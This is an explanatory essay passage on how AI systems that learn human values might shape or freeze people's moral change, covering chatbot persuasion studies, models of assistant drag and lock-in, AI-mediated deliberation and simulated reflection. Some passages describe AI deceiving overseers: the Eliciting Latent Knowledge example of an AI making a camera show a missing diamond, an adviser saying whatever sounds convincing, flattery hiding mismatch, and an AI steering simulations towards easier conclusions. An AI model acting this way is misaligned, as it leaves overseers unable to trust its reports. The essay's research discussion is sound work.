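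A second experiment, with 274 Americans, did include people who judged the dilemmas alone. Compared with them, people who had used the rule-based chatbot scored 0.77 standard deviations higher on following rules. All participants then rated 11 policies a local government might adopt, including abortion freedom, mandatory vaccination and the death penalty, none of which the chatbots had discussed. According to the researchers' analysis, the increase in rule-following lowered people's willingness to vote for each of the 11, although the policies appeal to very different voters. The chatbot that weighed results had no such effect.

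Lyu and colleagues suggest that people who worry about breaking a moral rule would rather leave things as they are than endorse a change that might be wrong. If so, an AI that discussed ethics only in terms of rules could make a population more resistant to change of any kind, even if nobody designed it to. But the analysis estimates this effect indirectly, from the link between people's scores and their views on the policies, which they gave right after the discussions.

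In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 people in Hong Kong, mostly in their early twenties, rated how immoral eight acts were from 1 to 9. One act was a teacher hitting a pupil's hand with a ruler for falling asleep in class. After each rating, they talked with a chatbot for five minutes. For four of the acts, the chatbot argued for a more lenient view if the rating was above 5 and a stricter one if it was below. For the other four, it discussed neutral subjects such as cats and dogs.

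| What the chatbot did | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Argued for leniency (47 people)** | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| **Argued for strictness (26 people)** | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| **Talked about something else (47 people)** | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.4 |

The shifts did not fade at all in two weeks, but the design makes them hard to interpret. People's ratings vary between occasions, so unusually high ratings tend to fall and unusually low ones tend to rise, whatever happens in between. The chatbot always pushed ratings in the direction they were likely to move anyway. The steady average in the bottom row doesn't rule out this explanation, because it mixes high ratings with low ones. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses did rule it out, but choosing at random which way the chatbot argued would have been more convincing.

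Participants found the chatbot that argued with them no more convincing than the one that talked about pets. The researchers conclude that people were unaware of the influence, though they never asked about it directly. If the researchers are right, people could not tell a value learner how much AI had shaped their answers.

Both studies of moral judgment ended after two weeks, so neither shows that an AI's effect on moral views can last as long as a value learner would wait between rounds.

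### When the assistant follows its user

The chatbots in these experiments had instructions to argue for a particular view, but most people who use a personal assistant want it to fit the views they already have. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind used a mathematical model to study how such an assistant might affect its user over a long time.

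Their model includes a person's values, *V*, and her assistant's picture of those values, *M*. It also includes *E*, the set of values that would serve her best under current conditions. Technology, the economy and other people's expectations keep changing, so *E* moves too. Leaving out random changes and the influence of friends, each step works like this:

- Conditions move by *v*.
- The person moves towards *E* by a fraction *w* of the distance, because life rewards values that fit.
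- The assistant's picture moves towards the person by a fraction *λ* of the distance, as it learns from her.
- The assistant pulls the person back towards its picture of her by a fraction *α* of the distance.

An assistant can influence a person's values without anyone intending it to. If it plans her week, picks her news and drafts her messages according to last year's values, it makes those values easier to keep. Tomašev and colleagues use *α* for the strength of an AI's influence on people. They call it "alignment strength" because they assume that people trust a closely matched assistant more and so let it influence them more, but it doesn't measure how well the AI serves them. As evidence that such influence exists, they cite earlier experiments, including one from 2024 in which short AI dialogues reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average for at least two months.

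If conditions keep moving at a steady speed, the person and the assistant eventually move at that speed too, each at a fixed distance behind. The assistant's picture moves by *λ*(*V* − *M*) per step, and this must equal *v*, so

*V* − *M* = *v*/*λ*

The person moves forward by *w*(*E* − *V*) and back by *α*(*V* − *M*). The difference must also equal *v*:

*w*(*E* − *V*) − *αv*/*λ* = *v*

Dividing by *w* gives her lag behind conditions:

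*E* − *V* = *v*/*w* + *αv*/(*λw*)

The term *v*/*w* is the lag she would have without any AI, and *αv*/(*λw*) is the lag the assistant adds. Both terms are proportional to *v*/*w*, so the assistant multiplies her existing lag by 1 + *α*/*λ* and adds the most lag for people who adapt most slowly.

This example uses the default settings in the paper's simulations, *α* = 0.1, *w* = 0.05 and *v* = 0.002, and assumes for illustration that each step lasts three months.

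| | Her own slowness | The assistant's drag | Total lag | How far behind she is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No AI influence** | 0.04 | 0 | 0.04 | 5 years |
| **Fast learning (*λ* = 0.5)** | 0.04 | 0.008 | 0.048 | 6 years |
| **Slow learning (*λ* = 0.1)** | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 10 years |

On this timescale, an assistant that updated its picture of her only by questioning her every five years would cause about as much drag as the one in the bottom row. One that questioned her every year would cause about as much as the one in the middle row. Asking more often can therefore remove nearly all of the drag, but it can't get her below 0.04, because the assistant can't learn values she hasn't formed yet.

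The drag is more obvious when conditions change suddenly. Suppose they jump once and then stay constant. Without AI influence, the person covers half the distance to the new *E* in about 14 steps, or three and a half years. With *α* = 0.1 and *λ* = 0.1, she needs about 25 steps. If the assistant's pull is five times as strong, she needs about 80 steps, or 20 years.

She may not notice that the assistant is holding her back, because the distance between them is *v*/*λ*, which doesn't depend on *α*. An assistant that holds her back a lot matches her exactly as well as one that hardly affects her, so she has no reason to stop using it. Tomašev and colleagues call this a *trust trap*, and flattery makes it worse by hiding what mismatch there is. Developers could fall into the trap too. If they tested the assistant in the bottom row by comparing its estimate of her values with her latest answers,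 they would find an error of only 0.02, although she was 0.08 behind conditions.

The drag can also spread to institutions. In an extension of the model, laws and customs move towards people's average values at a rate *κ*, while outside forces push them forward at speed *v*₀. Their actual speed is then

*v* = *v*₀ / [1 + (*κ*/*w*)(1 + *α*/*λ*)]

If *κ* equals *w*, institutions move at half the outside speed when there is no AI influence, and at a third of it when *α* equals *λ*. People who hold on to old values keep old laws in place, which gives them less reason to change.

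Faster learning makes an assistant more sensitive to passing slips in a person's answers, an effect the lag equation leaves out. If the slips are independent, an assistant with *λ* = 0.5 has about two and a half times as much random error in its estimate of the person's values as one with *λ* = 0.1. Tomašev and colleagues also warn that rapid adjustment could make the system swing back and forth.

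### What the model takes for granted

In the model, *E* is the best set of values only in the sense that it suits the conditions. For the owner of a Jamaican sugar plantation in 1780, those values included approval of slavery, so an owner who came to hate slavery would have moved away from *E*. The pig farmer who stopped wanting crates because dealers stopped buying crated pigs would count as a perfect success, although he had only adapted.

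A long lag can therefore be good. If a country gradually became less willing to let its citizens criticize the government, an assistant that held people to their older values would slow the decline. The lag equation measures how much an assistant slows changes in people's values, but Tomašev and colleagues accept that their model does not distinguish helpful change from harmful change, and that holding people to their older values might sometimes protect them.

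The model also lacks most of what makes real deliberation valuable. Its simulated friends influence each other only by moving towards their average opinion. Tomašev and colleagues prove that if everyone faces the same conditions, this influence does not change the average lag, however much people talk. But the British campaign against slavery worked by finding new arguments and spreading testimony that most people had never heard, not by averaging the opinions they already held. The model also leaves out generational replacement, because the same people stay in the simulated population throughout.

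A further assumption is that the assistant pulls people only towards their own past. The chatbot experiments don't support this, because in all of them the AI pulled people towards a view the researchers had chosen. They show that an AI can shift people's views, but they don't measure *α*, the pull of an outdated picture of oneself.

Commercial AI systems probably do some of both, since developers also train them on the company's own principles. In another extension, Tomašev and colleagues add a fixed set of company values, *C*, which attracts the assistant's picture at a rate *c*. Once everything has settled, the person feels a constant pull towards *C* of strength

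*α* × *c* / (*λ* + *c*)

With *α*, *λ* and *c* all at 0.1, this comes to 0.05. That equals *w*, so if conditions don't change, she ends up halfway between the values that suit her life and the company's values. Raising *λ* to 0.5 reduces the company's share from a half to a quarter. Learning from her more often helps here too, but some of the pull remains as long as the company's values stay the same.

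Asking people about their values more often helps less if the AI also controls what they find out. Suppose half of what the woman knows about the world reaches her through an assistant that selects information to fit its picture of her. In the model, this halves the rate at which she responds to real conditions and adds to the assistant's pull on her. With the earlier settings, her lag rises from 0.08 to 0.18. Even if the assistant learned her values instantly, her lag would still be 0.08, twice what it would be without AI. The assistant would cause part of what looks like her own slowness, and correcting that would take other sources of information rather than more questions about her values.

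### When everyone consults the same AI

An AI that learns from everyone and advises everyone can repeat a whole society's views back to it, as a personal assistant does with one person's views. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that this could lock a population into a false belief.

Suppose 100 people want to know how many years of life a new kidney usually adds. Each person regularly sees a little evidence of her own and tells the AI what she thinks. The AI combines the reports and announces the result, which each person treats as independent evidence. But the result already includes her opinion, so she counts that opinion twice. She then reports her increased confidence to the AI, which passes it back to everyone in the next announcement.

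Let *n* be the number of people, *a* the weight the AI gives each person's report, and *b* the weight each person gives the AI's announcement, where a weight of 1 means taking the other's stated confidence at face value. One trip round the loop multiplies the borrowed confidence by *nab*. If

*nab* > 1

then confidence grows exponentially, while real evidence arrives at a steady rate and soon hardly counts. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group then never settles on the truth. If *nab* is 1 or less, it eventually does. For 100 people, weights of 0.1 on both sides are just low enough. With weights of 0.2, each trip multiplies the borrowed confidence by four.

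This seems to contradict the lesson from Tomašev and colleagues, because learning more strongly from people protects them in the DeepMind model but traps them in Qiu and colleagues' model. The models differ in how people respond to the AI's output. In the DeepMind model, the assistant never makes anyone more certain, so people keep responding to new conditions at the same rate *w*. In Qiu and colleagues' model, people become so certain that new evidence no longer changes their views. Asking people often can therefore correct an outdated picture of them, but it can also reinforce views that they and the AI are only repeating to each other if the AI treats each answer as fresh evidence.

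The proof depends on people never realizing that the AI is repeating their own beliefs. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that fact-checking and knowledge the AI gets from other sources would work against lock-in, and that people may trust each report less as the group grows. The proof also concerns a question with a true answer. People dispute whether moral questions have one, but a society could become just as certain of a moral view by hearing it repeated.

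Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with 100 copies of a small language model, each playing a person with an opinion taken from an online debating forum. In every round, the copies consulted an authority that had only summarized their own opinions. They began in two opposing camps on whether the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg should have retired earlier, and after 200 rounds they held almost the same view. The simulation illustrates the mechanism, but the researchers told the copies how far to trust the authority, and real people may change their minds less easily.

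Their evidence from real users comes from WildChat, a collection of conversations with OpenAI's GPT models. After OpenAI released some new versions, the variety of ideas in people's messages dropped suddenly and stayed lower, as one would expect if the models were feeding people's own ideas back to them. In other cases variety increased, perhaps because people had found more uses for the models. People's messages are also only a rough guide to their values, since many are requests for help with work.

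A developer could reduce the AI's influence on the values it learns by giving less weight to answers it had probably influenced, but would first have to identify them. Comparing heavy users with people who rarely use AI would not be enough, because the two groups differ in other ways. A better test would randomly assign several thousand volunteers to assistants that either kept learning about them or relied on a year-old picture of them. If the people with outdated assistants changed their values less over the following years, the difference would give the first direct estimate of how much such assistants slow changes in their users' values.

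## Designs that combine real deliberation with simulated reflection

A value learner can use simulated reflection without treating its conclusions as binding. It might use a simulation to warn people about a decision they then make themselves, or simulate only the next small step in their thinking. These designs try to get some of a simulated thinker's foresight while keeping living people in charge.

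### Simulated thinkers as advisers

Carlsmith doubts that any idealized self could settle what he should value, but he still likes to consult one. He sometimes pictures a ghost of himself that can leave his body, travel anywhere in space and time, and replay history with small changes. The ghost has unlimited patience but isn't much smarter than he is, and he trusts it more for that reason. If it told him not to do something, he would be inclined to listen.

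Carlsmith then gives the ghost more freedom. It can copy itself, bring in people from any period, build new institutions or minds, and report back when it is ready. Some copies try out strange ways of thinking while others watch in case something goes wrong. He would readily defer to this civilization of ghosts at first, but would trust it less as it became more alien.

In an AI system, simulated thinkers would play the ghosts and send their reports to the public, who could accept or ignore them. That works well when a report contains an argument people can follow. When they can't follow the whole argument, they might still be able to check parts of it. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) discusses two ways to supervise an AI whose work is too big for one person to judge. A second AI can point out possible flaws, which helped people find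 more mistakes in summaries in an earlier experiment, or people can divide the work into pieces small enough to check.

Small chances of error add up, though. If an argument has 1,000 steps, and each step that passes inspection still has a 0.1% chance of containing a mistake, the whole argument is sound only about 37% of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). Some arguments may not divide into steps that a person can understand.

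It may also be hard to get an honest report. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault, while the owner sees only what a camera shows. The AI might act so that the screen shows a diamond when there is none in the vault. The owner would like to train it to answer questions about what it knows, but can reward only answers that people can check. A system that translates the AI's knowledge into human terms would do as well in that training as one that predicts what a person watching the screen would believe. The two give different answers only when the screen is misleading, which is when the owner most needs the truth.

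An adviser on values could fail in the same way. If developers train it on moral questions where people recognize a good answer, it may learn to say whatever people would find convincing. The diamond's owner could open the vault to check, but nobody can check what people would have concluded after three centuries of thought.

Ghosts who can't explain themselves could still tell people what to study. If they reported that people in 2300 will care a lot about fish, biologists could investigate what fish feel, and the public could judge the results for itself.

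### Handing authority forward a day at a time

An appendix to *Eliciting latent knowledge* sketches a design that asks people for much simpler judgements. Nobody has to evaluate the distant future. Each person only has to choose who should decide next:

1. The AI considers what it could do today and predicts what the person, *H*₀, would be like tomorrow in each case.
2. She asks simple questions about these possible successors, such as whether they have eaten, and picks the one she would most like to put in charge, *H*₁.
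3. The AI predicts whom *H*₁ would pick, whom that person would pick, and so on.
4. After many steps, the AI takes the action today that the last person in the chain would like best.

She would normally choose a version of herself, because she trusts people who are much like her. She could also choose someone else, for instance if she were dying or thought another person wiser.

Only the person's own choice is real, since the AI predicts all the others. But Christiano and colleagues expect the AI to need to predict only that people in the distant future will want to be alive, safe and able to act on their conclusions, not what they will think in any detail. In the meantime it can look after people according to present moral views and gather resources for them to use later. Most of the moral growth would therefore happen in real people, and the prediction would mainly stop the AI from leaving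 them powerless.

Christiano and colleagues offer this as a rough illustration, and it depends on getting honest answers from the AI, the unsolved problem their report addresses. Errors can also build up along the chain. Twenty years contain about 7,300 daily choices. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of handing authority to someone with worse values, and nobody later corrected the mistake, the chance of at least one such error would be about 52%. They reply that people already run this risk, because everyone's daily choices affect who they will be tomorrow. That is fair, but a powerful AI could offer people many more ways to change in a day than ordinary life does.

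Manipulation is harder to deal with because the person being manipulated may not notice it. In one of the report's examples, someone watches a ten-second advertisement chosen by a brilliant marketer who wants there to be more paperclips. Five years later he decides that paperclips are wonderful and devotes himself to making them, and nothing in those five years looks wrong to him.

The proposed defence compares him with the versions of himself who saw other advertisements. Beforehand, he had no strong preference about which advertisement he saw. If nearly all of those other versions place little value on paperclips, the AI should side with them. He doesn't need to understand how the manipulation worked, or even know that it happened.

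This rule can fail because an unusual outcome may be the healthy one. Christiano and colleagues imagine a case in which most possible atmospheres slowly drive people mad, so sane people are the exception. They would therefore let the AI overrule the average in favour of the conditions most like those humans are used to.

That exception wouldn't protect abolition. If Brown is right that the British campaign depended on unusual circumstances, most of the Britains that might have existed in 1800 would have kept slavery. All of them would have been equally familiar places to live, so an AI that followed the average might have treated the abolitionists as victims of manipulation. To rule that out, it would have to examine how the campaigners had persuaded people, which it couldn't learn by asking simple questions about meals and safety.

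The appendix has a better answer to the problem of an AI that makes people easy to please, which is to ask people in one possible future to judge a different one. An AI that turned Bob into a contented conspiracy theorist would then gain nothing from his contentment, because the judge would be a Bob it had left alone. The authors acknowledge that the judge may have different preferences from everyone in the future he is judging.

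### AI that helps groups deliberate

The American rules for allocating kidneys came out of a public deliberation that took 20 years. According to Tessler and colleagues, people objected in the early 2000s that the existing system might be unfair to some patients, including older ones. After many rounds of consultation, experts, patients and advocates arrived at a new algorithm that weighs ten variables, and doctors and patient groups widely praised it.

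Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher, to make deliberation faster. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works. About five people each write a private paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many possible group statements, a second predicts how each person would rank them, and the system uses those predictions to hold a simulated election. The participants then rank the leading drafts themselves, criticize the winner and vote on revised versions. A round takes about 15 minutes. The machine simulates only how participants will react to a statement, and they can correct its predictions almost immediately.

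The experiments involved 5,734 people in the UK. In 75 of the groups, one member with some training acted as a rival mediator and was promised a bonus for writing the preferred statement. The other members chose the machine's statement 56% of the time.

In three larger sets of groups, people became less divided, as the gap between the shares of people on each side of a question grew by about 8 percentage points. The gap didn't grow among 372 people who only read and rated one another's opinions. Mediation therefore seems to have reduced division, but the mediator may not need to be an AI, because the researchers saw similar convergence in rounds that the human mediator had won.

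Minorities made up 29% of the participants in divided groups and had about 29% of the influence on the first statements. Their share of the influence rose to 36% after participants had written their criticisms.

The team also ran an online citizens' assembly of 200 people who matched the UK population on age, ethnicity and several other characteristics. Over three weekly sessions, opinion moved in a consistent direction on five of nine questions. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. The evidence for the other three shifts was weaker, and opinion on Brexit did not move. Participants gave these ratings straight after the discussions. The Dallas voters' opinions had also moved a long way at that point, but drifted back within ten months.

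People can also reach agreement without growing morally. The machine doesn't check facts, and *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) notes that it gives participants no information, because its designers assumed they would already have it. Five people who all believed that pigs feel no pain could agree on a statement saying so in 15 minutes.

Other critics object to the goal itself. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's argument that a system built to find consensus may work against deliberation, and that Habermas did not think discussion should aim at consensus. Palomo Hernández adds that designers already commit to a view of what deliberation is for when they choose the target, training data and voting rule. The machine's developers had partly answered this criticism by saying that a group statement can describe a disagreement fairly without ending it. A value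 learner should still keep the individual opinions and criticisms. In 1780, for example, the case against slavery would more likely have appeared among the objections than in the statement everyone could accept.

The published experiments used groups of up to five. To include 1,000 people, Tessler and colleagues suggest dividing them into 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would combine the tables' statements in groups of ten, then combine the ten results into one. People could inspect the statements at each stage. Without these stages, it would be hard to tell whether a summary of 1,000 opinions included some that nobody held.

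Participants would still need time to read and write. *Habermolt* (2026) identifies this as the main limit on such systems and proposes that AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. This would save a lot of time, but it would mean relying on simulated reflection again.

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) asked people more directly about improvement. Their chatbot interviewed a representative sample of 500 Americans about three divisive requests for advice, one of them about abortion. Each interview produced a card describing what the person would pay attention to in that situation and cared about for its own sake. For example, if you are choosing a restaurant to meet an old friend, you need one that is open, but you value one where the two of you can really talk. On abortion, one card might be about helping a woman make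 her own choice, and another about helping her find people with more life experience.

Participants then compared pairs of cards and said which was wiser for the situation. Each answer adds an arrow from one value to the one judged wiser, and the arrows form a *moral graph*. About 89% of participants considered the final graph fair, even if others had not judged their value the wisest. Values from women who had sought advice about abortion often ranked near the top, although nobody had decided in advance to treat these women as experts.

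A value learner can learn from the arrows which changes people consider improvements, which a list of preferences doesn't show. Designers can also ask again and get arrows that point somewhere new, which Armstrong's slider didn't allow. But people draw the arrows using their present idea of wisdom. Slaveholders might have drawn an arrow from harshness to fatherly kindness and never considered freedom. The chatbot may also influence the result. Participants said the process left them with a better idea of what mattered to them, but they would probably have said the same if the chatbot had given them that idea.

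### Predicting the next change from history

*ProgressGym* (2024) aims to teach AI how people have overcome past moral mistakes, because its developers worry that AI will entrench today's. It uses nine centuries of text and 18 historical language models to set AI systems three tasks: following values as they change, predicting the next change, and managing the feedback between people's values and the AI's. It also offers two kinds of initial method, one that keeps learning and one that extrapolates.

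The simplest extrapolation assumes that the last change will repeat itself:

predicted *v*ₜ₊₁ = *v*ₜ + (*v*ₜ − *v*ₜ₋₁)

If support for banning pig crates rose from 36% to 40% between two rounds of questions, the prediction for the next round is 44%.

Armstrong rejected his slider because its designers would already know where everyone was going. An extrapolation is less rigid, because the next round of real answers can prove it wrong. But if the AI acts on the prediction in the meantime, it may help to make it come true. Suppose opinion would rise by *g* points a round without the AI, and the AI's actions add a fraction *k* of the change it predicts. Since the prediction repeats the last change, the rise settles at

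*g* / (1 − *k*)

With *g* = 1 and *k* = 0.5, opinion would rise by 2 points a round. The predictions would look accurate, but half of the rise would come from the AI. If *k* reached 1, the changes would grow every round. To find the real trend, developers would have to ask some people unaffected by the AI's actions.

A trend can also continue without being progress. A system that learned from a country's growing intolerance of criticism would predict more intolerance. Even a good record of past improvement may give little warning of the next improvement. The slave trade had grown enormously by 1780, so anyone extending that trend would have expected more slavery. Old texts also come mostly from people who could write and get their work preserved, which few slaves could do.

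### Who sets up the simulation

Anyone who runs a simulation of moral thinking can influence people's values without speaking to anyone. The designers decide whom to simulate, what the simulated people learn and in what order, whom they meet, and when they have thought enough.

The order in which simulated citizens learn things can affect what they conclude. Two teams might simulate the same 1,000 citizens thinking about pig crates for a century. One team first shows them in detail what a sow's life in a crate is like. The other starts with a farming family that would lose everything if crates became illegal. Both teams can truthfully say that they have given the citizens more information and a better imagination, yet they could get opposite answers even if every citizen eventually saw everything.

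A team that wants a particular answer can also keep changing the simulation until it gets one. If simulated citizens have a 10% chance of condemning crates in each reasonable-looking version, a team that runs 20 independent versions has an 88% chance of finding at least one in which they do (1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88). A pig producer could find a version in which they approve of crates the same way. The public should therefore insist that teams publish their settings beforehand and report every run. Letting opponents design some of the simulations would help even more. If the citizens condemned crates in a simulation designed by pig farmers, that would be much better evidence than the same result in a hundred runs designed by vegetarians.

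No person could script a century of conversation, so an AI would have to fill in most of the details. If some conclusions were easier for it to satisfy than others, it would have a reason to choose details that it expected to lead to the easier ones.

### One decision about pig crates

Suppose a country keeps a million sows in crates and has to decide in year 1 what kind of barns its farmers may build. The barns last 30 years. The country must also decide whether to pay to preserve a few old breeds that do well outdoors and will otherwise die out. At first 40% of adults want to ban crates. Support then rises by 0.85 percentage points a year, as in the earlier example where some adults changed their minds while younger people replaced older ones. It passes 50% in year 13 and reaches 56% in year 20.

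The government follows whatever its value learner reports. If the learner asks people again, it does so every five years, and the government bans crates once the learner finds a majority against them. In the version the government chose, the simulated thinkers condemn crates.

| | Year 1 | Year 20 | What nobody can undo | Where AI influence enters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Single snapshot** | Allows crates and ordinary barns; lets the old breeds die out | Still allows crates, though 56% object | About 20 years of crates; the loss of the breeds | Its policies keep cheap pork from crated pigs a normal part of life |
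| **Re-elicitation** | Does the same | Has banned crates since year 16; farmers have had to rebuild barns halfway through their lives | 15 years of crates; the loss of the breeds | Its policies between rounds, and the way it asks its questions |
| **Simulated reflection** | Bans crates at once, against the wishes of 60%; keeps the breeds | Still bans crates, whatever people now think | The closure of family farms that could not adapt | The settings of the simulation, and the ban itself |
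| **Combination** | Allows crates, but only in barns that farmers can convert; keeps the breeds | Has banned crates since year 16; farmers have converted their barns | 15 years of crates | The simulations, the predictions and the help it gives to discussions |

In the combined design, the government asks teams that disagree about pigs to run simulations and another team to predict public opinion. It uses the results only to decide which options to keep open. Suppose a convertible barn costs 10% more than an ordinary one, and rebuilding an ordinary barn after a ban would cost 60% of its original price. Ignoring interest, the convertible barn is worth the extra money if the chance of a ban is above about 17% (10 ÷ 60). People who think the simulated citizens are wrong about pigs can still agree that a ban is at least that likely.

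Living people make the decision about the crates. Before each round of questions, a sample of citizens visits farms, hears from vets and farmers, and discusses crates in small groups, with someone to speak for the pigs. The organizers randomly give half the groups an AI mediator and the other half a human one. If opinion moves by 9 points in the AI-mediated groups and 6 in the human-mediated groups, the organizers can attribute the extra 3 points to the AI, apart from chance variation. They should also withhold the predictions from participants until they have answered, because people who hear that opinion is shifting may change their answers to match.

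The combination saves the breeds and half the life of a great many barns, but it does no more for the sows than re-elicitation does. They spend 15 years in crates either way, which simulated reflection would have spared them. The government could not be sure in year 1 that the simulated citizens were right, but if they were, letting people make up their own minds did the sows terrible harm.

It might still not know in year 20. Under simulated reflection, 90% of adults might support the ban by then simply because they had got used to living without crates for 19 years, as the farmer did when dealers stopped buying his crated pigs. The designers would still say that people had come round as predicted, and a nationwide ban would leave nobody in the country to compare them with.

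The government could learn more by banning crates in one region for five years. This would spare some of the sows immediately, and people could see what happened to prices, farmers and pigs before deciding for the whole country. If people in the region regretted the ban, they could bring the crates back. The simulation would have influenced people by prompting the trial, but they would be judging what had actually happened to them and their neighbours.
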